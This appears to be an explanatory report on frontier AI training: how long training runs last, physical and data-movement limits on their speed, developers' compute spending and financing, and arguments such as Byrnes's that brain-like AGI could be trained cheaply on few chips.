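| EXAONE 4.0 | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 | 2.0 × 10²² |

Training compute grew about 1,100-fold between GPT-3 and Grok 3. Runs became six times as long, and faster clusters account for the rest of the increase. Nearly all of the increase in length came before GPT-4. Six models on the full list used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and each took between 89 and 104 days to train. Grok 3 used 17 times as much computation as GPT-4 in slightly less time. The May 2027 date deserves little confidence because it extrapolates growth in run length that seems to have stopped among the largest runs in 2023.

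The longer runs in the table belong to developers with slower clusters. Falcon-180B and EXAONE 4.0 were trained with about as much computation a day as GPT-3 was in 2020, and their developers made up for the slow pace by training for longer. The longest run in the table is OpenAI Five's, at 296 days, or almost ten months. That is past Epoch AI's central estimate of the limit on a run's length but within its range.

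The evidence for 2026 is indirect because developers of leading models seldom disclose run lengths. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, a personal blog post, describes pretraining as a "multi-month run", in line with Chan and colleagues' figure of up to three months or more. The blogger quizzed models on dated news events to find where each one's knowledge fades, and speculates from the results that Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards all come from one pretraining run, whose data ended around late December 2025. If so, the gap between two releases is a poor guide to the length of a run, because a developer can release several models while it pretrains the next one.

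### Does the formula explain these lengths?

*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* (2023), a forum post by a student mentored by an Epoch AI researcher, compared the formula with data on 95 training runs. The longest run lasted six months, which was consistent with all the limits except the shortest, but the data fit the reasoning behind the limits less well.

Developers don't seem to have shortened runs so that they could start later with better chips. Their chips were on average 2.54 years out of date and gave about half the performance per dollar of the best available. If developers had been making this trade, longer runs would also have used less efficient chips than shorter ones in the same year, because they had to start earlier. No such pattern appeared, except in 2016, for which there were only four runs. New chips come out every year or two, so delaying a run by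 a month usually gains nothing. Researchers connected with EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, told the author that they didn't plan around future hardware or algorithms because these were too hard to predict.

The post gives more than 95% confidence that the formula doesn't describe how developers chose run lengths in the past, and the evidence for this is good. That evidence is a much weaker objection to using the formula as an upper limit. Sevilla and colleagues argued that developers don't need to calculate the best length, because those who stray far from it will lose to those who don't. The formula also counts the full price of the chips as a cost of a single run, but the developer can use them afterwards for another model or for customers. This makes it cheaper to buy many chips late and train briefly, so correcting the formula would shorten the best run further.

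Few runs have passed the limit, but that is weak evidence for it. Most stopped long before coming near it, presumably because their developers wanted a product or had run out of good data. The limit also applies only if the developer cannot change its methods during a run. According to the EleutherAI researchers, developers sometimes switch to new techniques partway through, and OpenAI lengthened GPT-4's training by changing its hardware midway. If a developer could adopt every improvement as it appeared, waiting to start would bring no benefit, and training might continue indefinitely.

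### Why more chips can't shorten a run without limit

A developer can use more chips to train a model sooner, but training happens in steps that must run one after another. Each step processes a batch of tokens and then adjusts the parameters. Many chips can share the work of one step, but they can't start the next until it has finished, so a faster run needs either fewer steps or quicker ones.

Larger batches reduce the number of steps up to a point. Each token gives a noisy indication of how the parameters should change, and averaging over more tokens removes some of the noise. Once the average is precise, extra tokens add little. In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues conjectured this relationship:

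progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + *c* ÷ *b*)

Here *b* is the batch size and *c* is the critical batch size, beyond which returns diminish quickly. A batch of the critical size achieves half the maximum progress per step. A batch ten times as large achieves 91%, so the developer does ten times as much computation for only 1.8 times the progress.

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly in two open language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took copies saved at different stages of training, continued each one with several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did no harm. The critical size began near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens (4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each). They then retrained the smaller model, starting with small batches and doubling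 the batch size as the critical size rose. The new run took 43% fewer steps and gave a slightly better result.

Bigger runs can use bigger batches, but they still need more steps. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a law, fitted by Zhang and colleagues, in which the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens to the power 0.47. With ten times the data, batches can be about three times as large, so the run needs about 3.4 times as many steps. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the relationship between batch size and steps depends on the amount of data but hardly at all on the size of the model. To finish a bigger run in the same time, a developer therefore has to make each step faster.

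It does this by dividing a step among more chips, which then have to exchange more data. Much of a chip's work is multiplying square blocks of numbers. If the developer halves the sides of the blocks, each multiplication takes an eighth of the arithmetic but still involves a quarter of the data. As the blocks get smaller, the chips therefore spend more of their time waiting for data.

In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modelled how large a three-month training run on Nvidia's H100 chips could be. They found that utilisation begins to fall at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 40 times the estimate for Grok 4. At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, adding chips no longer helps at all, because a signal takes microseconds to pass through a chip or between two chips, and a run of that size has too many layers and steps to complete one after another in three months.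 Funding would probably run out earlier, since they calculated that 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

Both limits are rough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that simple versions of the calculation could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100, and the result depends heavily on how quickly batches can grow. They assumed that the critical batch size grows as training compute to the power of one sixth. With a power of about one third, which one Chinese developer had reported, the first limit rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. They considered that optimistic. If data grows with the square root of compute, Zhang's law implies a power of about 0.24. This is between their two assumptions and suggests that their main estimate is somewhat too low.

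Their formulas also give the minimum length of a run of a given size. A longer run has time for more data, and more data justifies a larger model, which more chips can work on at once. The largest efficient run therefore grows with the square of the time allowed. If the limit for 90 days is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, Grok 3's 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could have been done in about 12 days instead of the actual 90, with seven or eight times as many chips. If that limit is wrong by a factor of ten, the 12 days become 4 or 38. Both are still much shorter than 90 days, so the length of today's largest runs seems to reflect how many chips developers have more than any physical limit on training speed.

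Hardware and software have changed since 2024. In a 2026 post promoting its own equipment, NVIDIA explains that mixture-of-experts models have made communication a bigger problem. At every layer, each token has to travel to the chips that hold its "experts" and back, and eventually adding chips no longer makes training faster. To address this, NVIDIA offers a rack that joins 72 chips by very fast links, compared with eight in the systems that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled. Developers can now also train on several clusters at once, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI. This lets them use more chips than one site can hold, so training compute can keep growing even if runs stay at three months.

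### Thirty subjective years in 140 days

These limits apply to language models, which learn from millions of tokens at a time. A machine that learned more like a person might have to go through its experience in order. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes estimated how long that would take, assuming that a thirty-year upbringing needs 10²⁴ FLOP. By his figures, AlphaStar's training used 10²³ FLOP and took 14 days. If the upbringing parallelised equally well, it would need ten times the computation and take 140 days. Thirty years is about 11,000 days, so the machine would go through its experience about 80 times as fast as a person.

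Byrnes seems to have combined figures from two versions of AlphaStar. The 14-day training time is for the version that HEXUS, a technology news site, described in January 2019. Epoch AI lists the version that DeepMind published that October as taking 44 days and 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. With those figures, the upbringing would run at 27 subjective seconds per second and take about 400 days, which is still far less than thirty years. This estimate assumes 2019 hardware.

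A more serious weakness of the comparison is that AlphaStar gained experience by playing many games at once. HEXUS reports up to 200 years of play per agent in those 14 days. What a child learns at ten depends on what she learned at nine, so a developer can't run the years of one childhood at the same time on different groups of chips. To speed up a single life, the chips have to work together on each moment of it.

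Byrnes recognised that communication between chips might prevent this. A 2015 comparison by AI Impacts, a research group, implied that the supercomputers of the time couldn't quite pass messages fast enough to simulate a brain in real time. Byrnes thought the comparison was too pessimistic, because most connections in the brain are short. If each chip simulated a small cube of brain, only about a thousandth of the messages would have to travel between chips.

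The delay for each message matters as well as the number of messages. If the chips must exchange results once for every millisecond of the brain's activity, and each exchange takes the 9 microseconds that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed, the learner can run at most about 110 times as fast as a person. Byrnes's figure of 80 is just possible, but to use its full speed on a single life, the imaginary cluster that could do 10²⁴ FLOP in three days would have to run that life about 4,000 times as fast as a person's. It could use its full speed only if many copies lived different lives and pooled what they learned, or if, as Byrnes expects, the algorithm needed less frequent exchanges than the brain.

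Slow feedback from the physical world would be harder to avoid. Byrnes's example is a learner that must spend tens of thousands of hours controlling a real robot, without being able to share the work among copies. If a fraction *f* of the thirty years has to happen at the speed of the world and the rest runs 80 times faster, then:

calendar time = 30 years × [*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ 80]

This gives about 137 days if *f* is zero, 245 days if 1% of the experience must be physical, and 3.3 years if 10% must be. In the last case, infinitely fast chips would save only about four months.

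Byrnes thought it highly unlikely that a large share of training would take place in the physical world. He expected developers to use videos, books and virtual environments, with a little real-world practice at the end, and noted that people adapt quickly to the opposite change when they put on a virtual-reality headset. This seems reasonable for handling objects, which people have filmed extensively and simulators can imitate, but less so for skills that depend on new experiments. At Byrnes's speed, a learner would live through eighty subjective years while waiting one year for a result.

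## How much has been spent, and can the spending go on?

The largest training runs stopped getting longer in 2023, so developers have since increased training compute mainly by using more and better chips, which has raised the cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of the final training run for models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they were released. Its main method spread the purchase price of the chips over their working life, charged each run for the hours it used, and added networking and electricity. As a check, the paper also multiplied the chip-hours by cloud rental prices. At rental prices, the cost had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.1 to 3.1). Growth at that rate multiplies the cost by about 1,500 in eight years.

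For a newer run, Epoch AI estimated the inputs for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. It thinks OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

The estimated cost ranges from $130 million, using all the low values, to $1.2 billion, using all the high ones. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost about $700 million at the chip speed, utilisation and rent assumed earlier for the imaginary run. The real cost may have been higher, because developers get less computation out of each chip-hour in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

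The price doesn't rise with every model. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI trained its 2025 flagship with less computation than the model before. Epoch AI thinks market pressure left OpenAI too little time to scale up the later stages of training, and expected the next flagship to use more computation than GPT-4.5. It also thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

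### What it costs to find out what to train

OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on running its models for users, and $1 billion on research compute. The $1 billion is only part of the research bill, which OpenAI spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion, which, added to the $3 billion for training, makes $5 billion for research and development. The final training runs of all the models OpenAI released over roughly the following year cost about $500 million. OpenAI therefore spent about nine dollars on trial runs, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models for every dollar on final runs.

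Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their research spending when they joined the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs at 22.6% of that spending for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. A company that follows others can see what worked for them, so it should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. Only MiniMax fits this expectation, and its figure falls to about 12% without one family of video models. These percentages are shares of money, but the final runs' share of the actual FLOP is probably larger, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

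Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic doesn't say how much of this paid for final training runs. If they took a tenth of it, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, they cost about $600 million in six months.

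Staying at the frontier costs roughly five to ten times the price usually quoted for a model. An AI that took over the research would have to spend that much too, unless it needed fewer experiments than people do.

### Who is paying

Most of the chips belong to large technology companies, some of which rent them to developers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta. In January 2026 the four expected to spend at least $640 billion that year, and by the end of October their forecasts came to $720–740 billion. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), a survey on a German investment site, also lists the plans of Oracle, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and two smaller cloud companies, which bring the total to about $970 billion.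 Some of this money buys things unrelated to AI, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also puts worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

Adding the developers' compute bills to these sums would count the same spending twice. When OpenAI rents a data centre from Microsoft, Microsoft records the chips as capital spending, and OpenAI then pays for the same chips through its monthly rent.

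Some of the figures are much more reliable than others. An American prospectus must include audited annual accounts, but its half-year figures can be unaudited, and a breakdown such as spending on compute may come from outside the audited statements. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) took its 2025 figures from a draft that Anthropic had not yet made public.

| Spending | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
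| OpenAI's compute, 2024 | $6.8 billion | Investor documents that journalists saw, partly projections, with Epoch AI's adjustment for research |
| OpenAI's compute, 2025 | about $16 billion | Press reports |
| OpenAI's compute, 2026 | about $50 billion | Company plan, from testimony by its president, Greg Brockman |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, 2025 | $7.33 billion | Company figure in a draft prospectus that Reuters saw |
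| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | Company figure in the published prospectus |
| Capital spending of the four largest companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts |

Outsiders know OpenAI's longer-term plans only from the press. In September 2025, The Information reported the company's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, under a headline about a "$350 billion computing cost problem". In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) converted these forecasts into amounts of computation and estimated that OpenAI's compute would keep growing at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. The forecasts are now more than a year old, and OpenAI may have changed its plans.

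### Why one large payment is not enough

A chip loses much of its value while it still works perfectly, because the amount of computation the same money buys grows by 35% a year. A rival who spends the same amount 2.3 years later gets twice as much computation, and one who spends it five years later gets four and a half times as much.

Suppose a company spends the same amount on chips every year and scraps them after five years. Its total computing power grows quickly until it starts scrapping chips. After that, the total grows by 35% a year, because each year's new chips replace less powerful ones that cost the same. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. With constant spending, computing power would therefore still grow, but much more slowly than developers are used to.

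Final runs also keep getting more expensive. If the trend that Cottier and colleagues found had continued from GPT-4.5's estimated $390 million in 2024, a leading run would cost $2.4 billion in 2026 and $15 billion in 2028.

Developers must also commit to spending before they know what they will earn. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that Anthropic has to book much of its capacity years ahead, without knowing how much its customers will use. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) traces another total, $518 billion, to the earlier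 draft and a third, $807 billion, to a press estimate that includes conditional deals. Anthropic would owe about 80% of the $518 billion even if it never used the capacity.

### Does revenue cover the bill?

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent twice as much on compute and infrastructure as it earned. A year later it spent 55 cents on these for each dollar of revenue, because revenue had grown 14-fold, to $16.3 billion. It kept about 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving paying customers, and about 66 cents after partner fees and marketing as well, by Tom's Hardware's estimate. So Anthropic makes money on serving customers in 2026, contrary to the common suspicion that AI companies lose money on every answer. Its research and training cost more than that margin brings in, although the company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter before an operating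 loss of $567 million in the third.

Headlines gave a far larger loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge that involved no cash payment. Anthropic had borrowed from investors who could swap their loans for shares, and the charge reflected the rising value of that right as the company became more valuable. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion of it.

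Future bills are much larger than past ones. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year. Its commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that pace. Tom's Hardware estimates that five of Anthropic's largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. Revenue would have to grow by half just to pay for those five. That is possible, since revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone, but a company can't count on many more quarters like that one.

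The companies that own the data centres are further from breaking even on their investment. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that the combined free cash flow of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Free cash flow is the cash left after running the business and paying for new equipment. Amazon invested $75.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its cloud business took in $46 billion. The comparison is a little unfair because a data centre earns money for years after its owner pays for it, but the owners still have to find the cash now.

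### Power, chips and capital

In 2024, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with power and chip production among the tightest limits. That is 400 times the estimated training compute for Grok 4. If the run lasted 8.6 months, the best length by Epoch AI's formula, it would need the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at 40% utilisation, slightly more than all the AI computing power that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

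**Power.** OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, three times as much as a year before, and Epoch AI estimates that they held the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. At that ratio, the hypothetical run would draw about 25 gigawatts, though more efficient chips will lower the requirement. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for all its work, and even 12 gigawatts would be only about half of what the run needs. Getting permission to connect to the grid is also difficult. In June 2026, IBTimes UK reports, the American energy regulator ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft has already cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

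Leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the chip industry grows for a few more years by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share is 20% and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, they will have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. Anthropic has already rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI. Rents for AI chips rose by around 30% in early 2026, a sign that supply was not keeping up with demand.

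Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their growth depends on how fast manufacturers can make more. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold annual growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of what the world economy now produces. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Manufacturers also need time to build factories for processors and the fast memory that goes with them, so money alone can't raise output at once.

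The largest technology companies used to pay for data centres out of profits, but in 2026 they turned increasingly to lenders and shareholders. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that five of them sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027 and leave the companies $163 billion short of cash. After the October results, the market value of the four largest spenders fell by almost $900 billion. Yet three weeks later Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest share offering on record. It raised another $26 billion privately from companies including suppliers such as Nvidia, Google and the chip manufacturer TSMC. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026) also lists the memory maker Micron. Some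 of the $26 billion will return to the suppliers as payment for chips, so the private investment is weaker evidence of confidence than the public sale.

If revenue growth falters, capital seems likely to be the first of the three limits that companies reach, since they already spend more than they take in. If revenue keeps multiplying, power and chip production become the limits. Developers can also choose to hold back. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

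### What slower growth would do

Whitfill and colleagues built a model of how METR's time horizon would respond if compute grew more slowly. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. They also assume that researchers improve *A* by running experiments, and that good ideas get harder to find. Under these assumptions, growth settles down to:

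growth of *A* = *k* × growth of experimental compute

growth of horizon = *e* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

Here *k* measures how productive experiments are, and *e* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The three estimate *e* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *k* at OpenAI. With these values and compute growing fourfold a year, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR measured for 2019–2025. If spending stopped growing and compute grew only 1.35-fold a year, the rate at which chips improve, the horizon would double every 31 months.

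To check that *e* is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two openly released families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers used the same methods and varied the amount of computation. One common slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation in the horizons, and 95% after correcting for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The researchers don't consider the evidence decisive, because it comes from only two families and the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

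With OpenAI's spending forecasts as input, models are projected to reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the levelling off is real, the delays get longer, and even a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

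Those dates now look too late. A month of work is about 167 hours, 3.4 doublings beyond the 16 hours that METR's measurements had reached by May 2026. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, AI systems would reach a month in the first half of 2028, about when OpenAI's planned slowdown begins. METR's newer estimate of 89 days per doubling since 2024 also weakens the model's assumption that horizons and compute have both grown at constant rates. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their projected delays are too long if returns to compute are rising. The model is still useful for horizons of years, because a slowdown would have time to delay those.

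Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. Automated researchers could change much more, but the three exclude a software intelligence explosion by assumption, because they treat compute as the bottleneck and give extra labour no effect. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers expected limits on compute to slow horizon growth somewhat. They also thought AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed progress up again. By METR's measurements, the best models are near that point now, before any slowdown in spending.

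Toby Ord reached a similar forecast of slower progress through different reasoning. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a forum discussion from February 2026, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He thought developers could increase the computation used for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched the amount used for pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again before further increases cost too much.

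This reflects Ord's view that scaling was always an inefficient way to improve models. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining prediction error takes a million times as much computation, which means that error is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. If compute grows fourfold a year, one halving takes ten years. These figures are hard to interpret, because small reductions in prediction error have come with large gains in what models can do.

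*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a reply on LessWrong, points out that effective compute would keep growing even if AI's share of the economy stopped rising. Algorithms contribute threefold growth a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so effective compute would grow 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. That rate is probably too high, because researchers found those better algorithms while their budgets for experiments were growing rapidly. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, algorithmic progress would eventually slow too, and effective compute would take about 3.5 years to grow tenfold. Epoch AI also sees no reason to expect progress to stop when spending levels off.

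### Has spending caused the progress, and does superintelligence require it?

Compute and time horizons have both grown exponentially, but so have OpenAI's staff, its revenue and the effort it puts into training data. The two trends alone therefore don't establish that more compute lengthened the time horizons. The comparison within model families is better evidence, because it holds the method fixed and varies the computation by about four orders of magnitude. Together with the preceding decade of scaling experiments, it is strong evidence that more spending produced better models.

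The same evidence is little help in working out what superintelligence requires. It shows how much a given method improves with more computation, but nobody has data on undiscovered methods. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress comes from experimental compute, so their model can't show that the same progress is impossible with less of it. The nine dollars OpenAI spent on other research for every dollar of final training is likewise the cost of searching for methods the way people do now.

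Even if reaching AGI takes heavy spending, a sudden transition to superintelligence may not require spending to continue at the same rate. If a developer's computing power grows fourfold a year, it grows by about 40% in three months. If investors panicked on the day AGI arrived, the developer could lose that 40%, but its installed chips would keep running, since much of their cost would already be spent or under contract. The claim that a lack of money would slow a three-month transition therefore depends on the AI being unable to make much progress with the chips its developer already had.

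## Could general intelligence be reached cheaply?

Intelligence may cost less than developers have spent on it so far. A human brain learns to do research on 20 watts. Steven Byrnes argued in 2021 that a brain-like algorithm would need far less computation than Cotra assumed, and in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he makes a longer argument based on the brain's low power use. He expects a small group with a few chips to produce superintelligence soon after someone works out how the brain learns.

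### From one brain to one graphics card

Byrnes describes the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units, which start with random connections. Readers who doubt that the cortex is so uniform can apply his argument to the whole brain, because its design still has to fit in the genome. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people used this one brain design to invent farming, science and computers. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core. He thinks language models lack it, and that developers make up for this with enormous amounts of computation and engineering.

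His estimate of the computation comes from *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). It uses Carlsmith's method, but with the low figures for the number of synapses and the work per spike:

10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

Byrnes then reduces his estimate by another factor of perhaps 100, because a programmer who understood the algorithm wouldn't have to simulate neurons. He admits he doesn't justify the figure, but he illustrates the reasoning with the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at 3 megahertz. One programmer's exact imitation of it ran poorly on a PC a thousand times as fast. Rougher imitations that played the same games had run well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s.

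Byrnes therefore regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. He gave 75% odds that a PC with this card could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, once people had spent about three years making the algorithm efficient.

Memory is a weaker part of the estimate. Byrnes first thought that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of useful information, which the card could read through a hundred times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so with the higher limit the estimate depends on his separate argument that most memories are dormant at any given moment. He did not change his odds. His biggest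 doubt was that researchers might miss some principle the brain uses and compensate with brute force, which he thinks is roughly what they are doing now.

Byrnes expects training from scratch to take a couple of weeks on about ten Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, those chips would do about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP in two weeks. But twenty years of thought at his upper limit of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP, which would take them six months. His two weeks therefore require an algorithm that runs on less than a tenth of that limit, or one that needs much less than twenty years of thought to learn. Training would be cheap either way. At $2 per chip-hour, two weeks would cost less than $7,000 and six months less than $90,000.

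Byrnes's boldest estimate is that once the new method does anything clearly relevant to AGI, people will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, and at most about two calendar years. The scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same stretch. Byrnes reasons that language models get close to human level by imitating human text, while a brain-like learner has to work things out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go only by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman took little more. On this view, the transition would be sudden even if the AI never did any research on itself.

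Thirty person-years would cost $30 million even at $1 million each. But Byrnes starts counting only once the method works to some extent. He says people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand how the cortex learns, and he guesses that the new method is still 5 to 25 years away. He argues that AGI will be cheap to build once someone knows how, which could be true even if the search for the method is long and expensive. Only the cost after the discovery matters for the speed of the transition.

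### Small teams that bet on ideas

Eliezer Yudkowsky held an older and more extreme version of this view. In the scenario associated with him, a small team's program improves itself on very little hardware and goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes him as saying that a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence on a 286, a chip from 1982. He also wouldn't be surprised if human programmers eventually managed it on a 1995 home computer, though they might need a hundred or a thousand years to get fairly close.

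Byrnes doubts the claim about the 286, partly because that chip can use only 16 megabytes of memory. In any case, Yudkowsky was describing how efficient a mind could eventually become. The first AGI could be far less efficient and still fit his view, as long as it could then improve itself quickly.

John Carmack, the programmer known for the games *Doom* and *Quake*, is trying to build AGI with a small team. He has said that the code for AGI will probably be tens of thousands of lines long, short enough for one person to write. His company, Keen Technologies, raised $20 million in 2022. In 2025 he demonstrated a robot that learns Atari games by watching the screen through a camera and moving a real joystick. The robot tests whether a program can learn in real time from an untidy physical setup, which many game-playing programs never have to do, but it is a long way from general intelligence.

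Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is a much more expensive bet on ideas. He told Patel in November 2025 that it had raised $3 billion, 150 times as much as Keen raised in 2022. It had released no product by then. Sutskever argued that research needs some computation but not the largest amount anyone can buy. His example was the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, using no more than 64 chips in any experiment. That is good evidence that a small experiment can reveal an important idea, but turning this one into GPT-4 took six more years and about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

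### Why has nobody found it?

Byrnes argues that a cheap route to AGI could exist even though no company has found one, despite the potential profit. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but notes that people could have invented wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin much earlier than they did. A proof can also be short but very hard to find, and he cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize.

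Few people were looking for a better suitcase, so that example is weak. The comparison with mathematics is stronger, and the brain is the strongest example because it proves that an efficient general learner is possible. But if many capable people have searched for decades without success, the algorithm is probably hard to find, even if it takes only a few lines to write down. The objection is therefore a better reason to doubt that the algorithm will be found early than to doubt that the machine could be cheap.

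Others expect language models to reach superintelligence before any rival method gets started. Byrnes argued in 2025 that they never would, even with more reinforcement learning and better tools, and that people would find this out quite soon. He pointed out that no AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. Since then, METR's longest measured time horizon has risen from about two hours to at least 16. This makes his claim that language models will never get there harder to defend, but it doesn't refute it, because a software task with a clear goal is much easier than building a company.

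Language models might also find the new algorithm themselves. Byrnes doubts this, and adds that it wouldn't matter much to him, since he is worried about what happens after the discovery. But it would matter for the cost, because the cheap algorithm would then be a product of the expensive models. The developers of those models, who already have enormous clusters, would probably also have the algorithm first.

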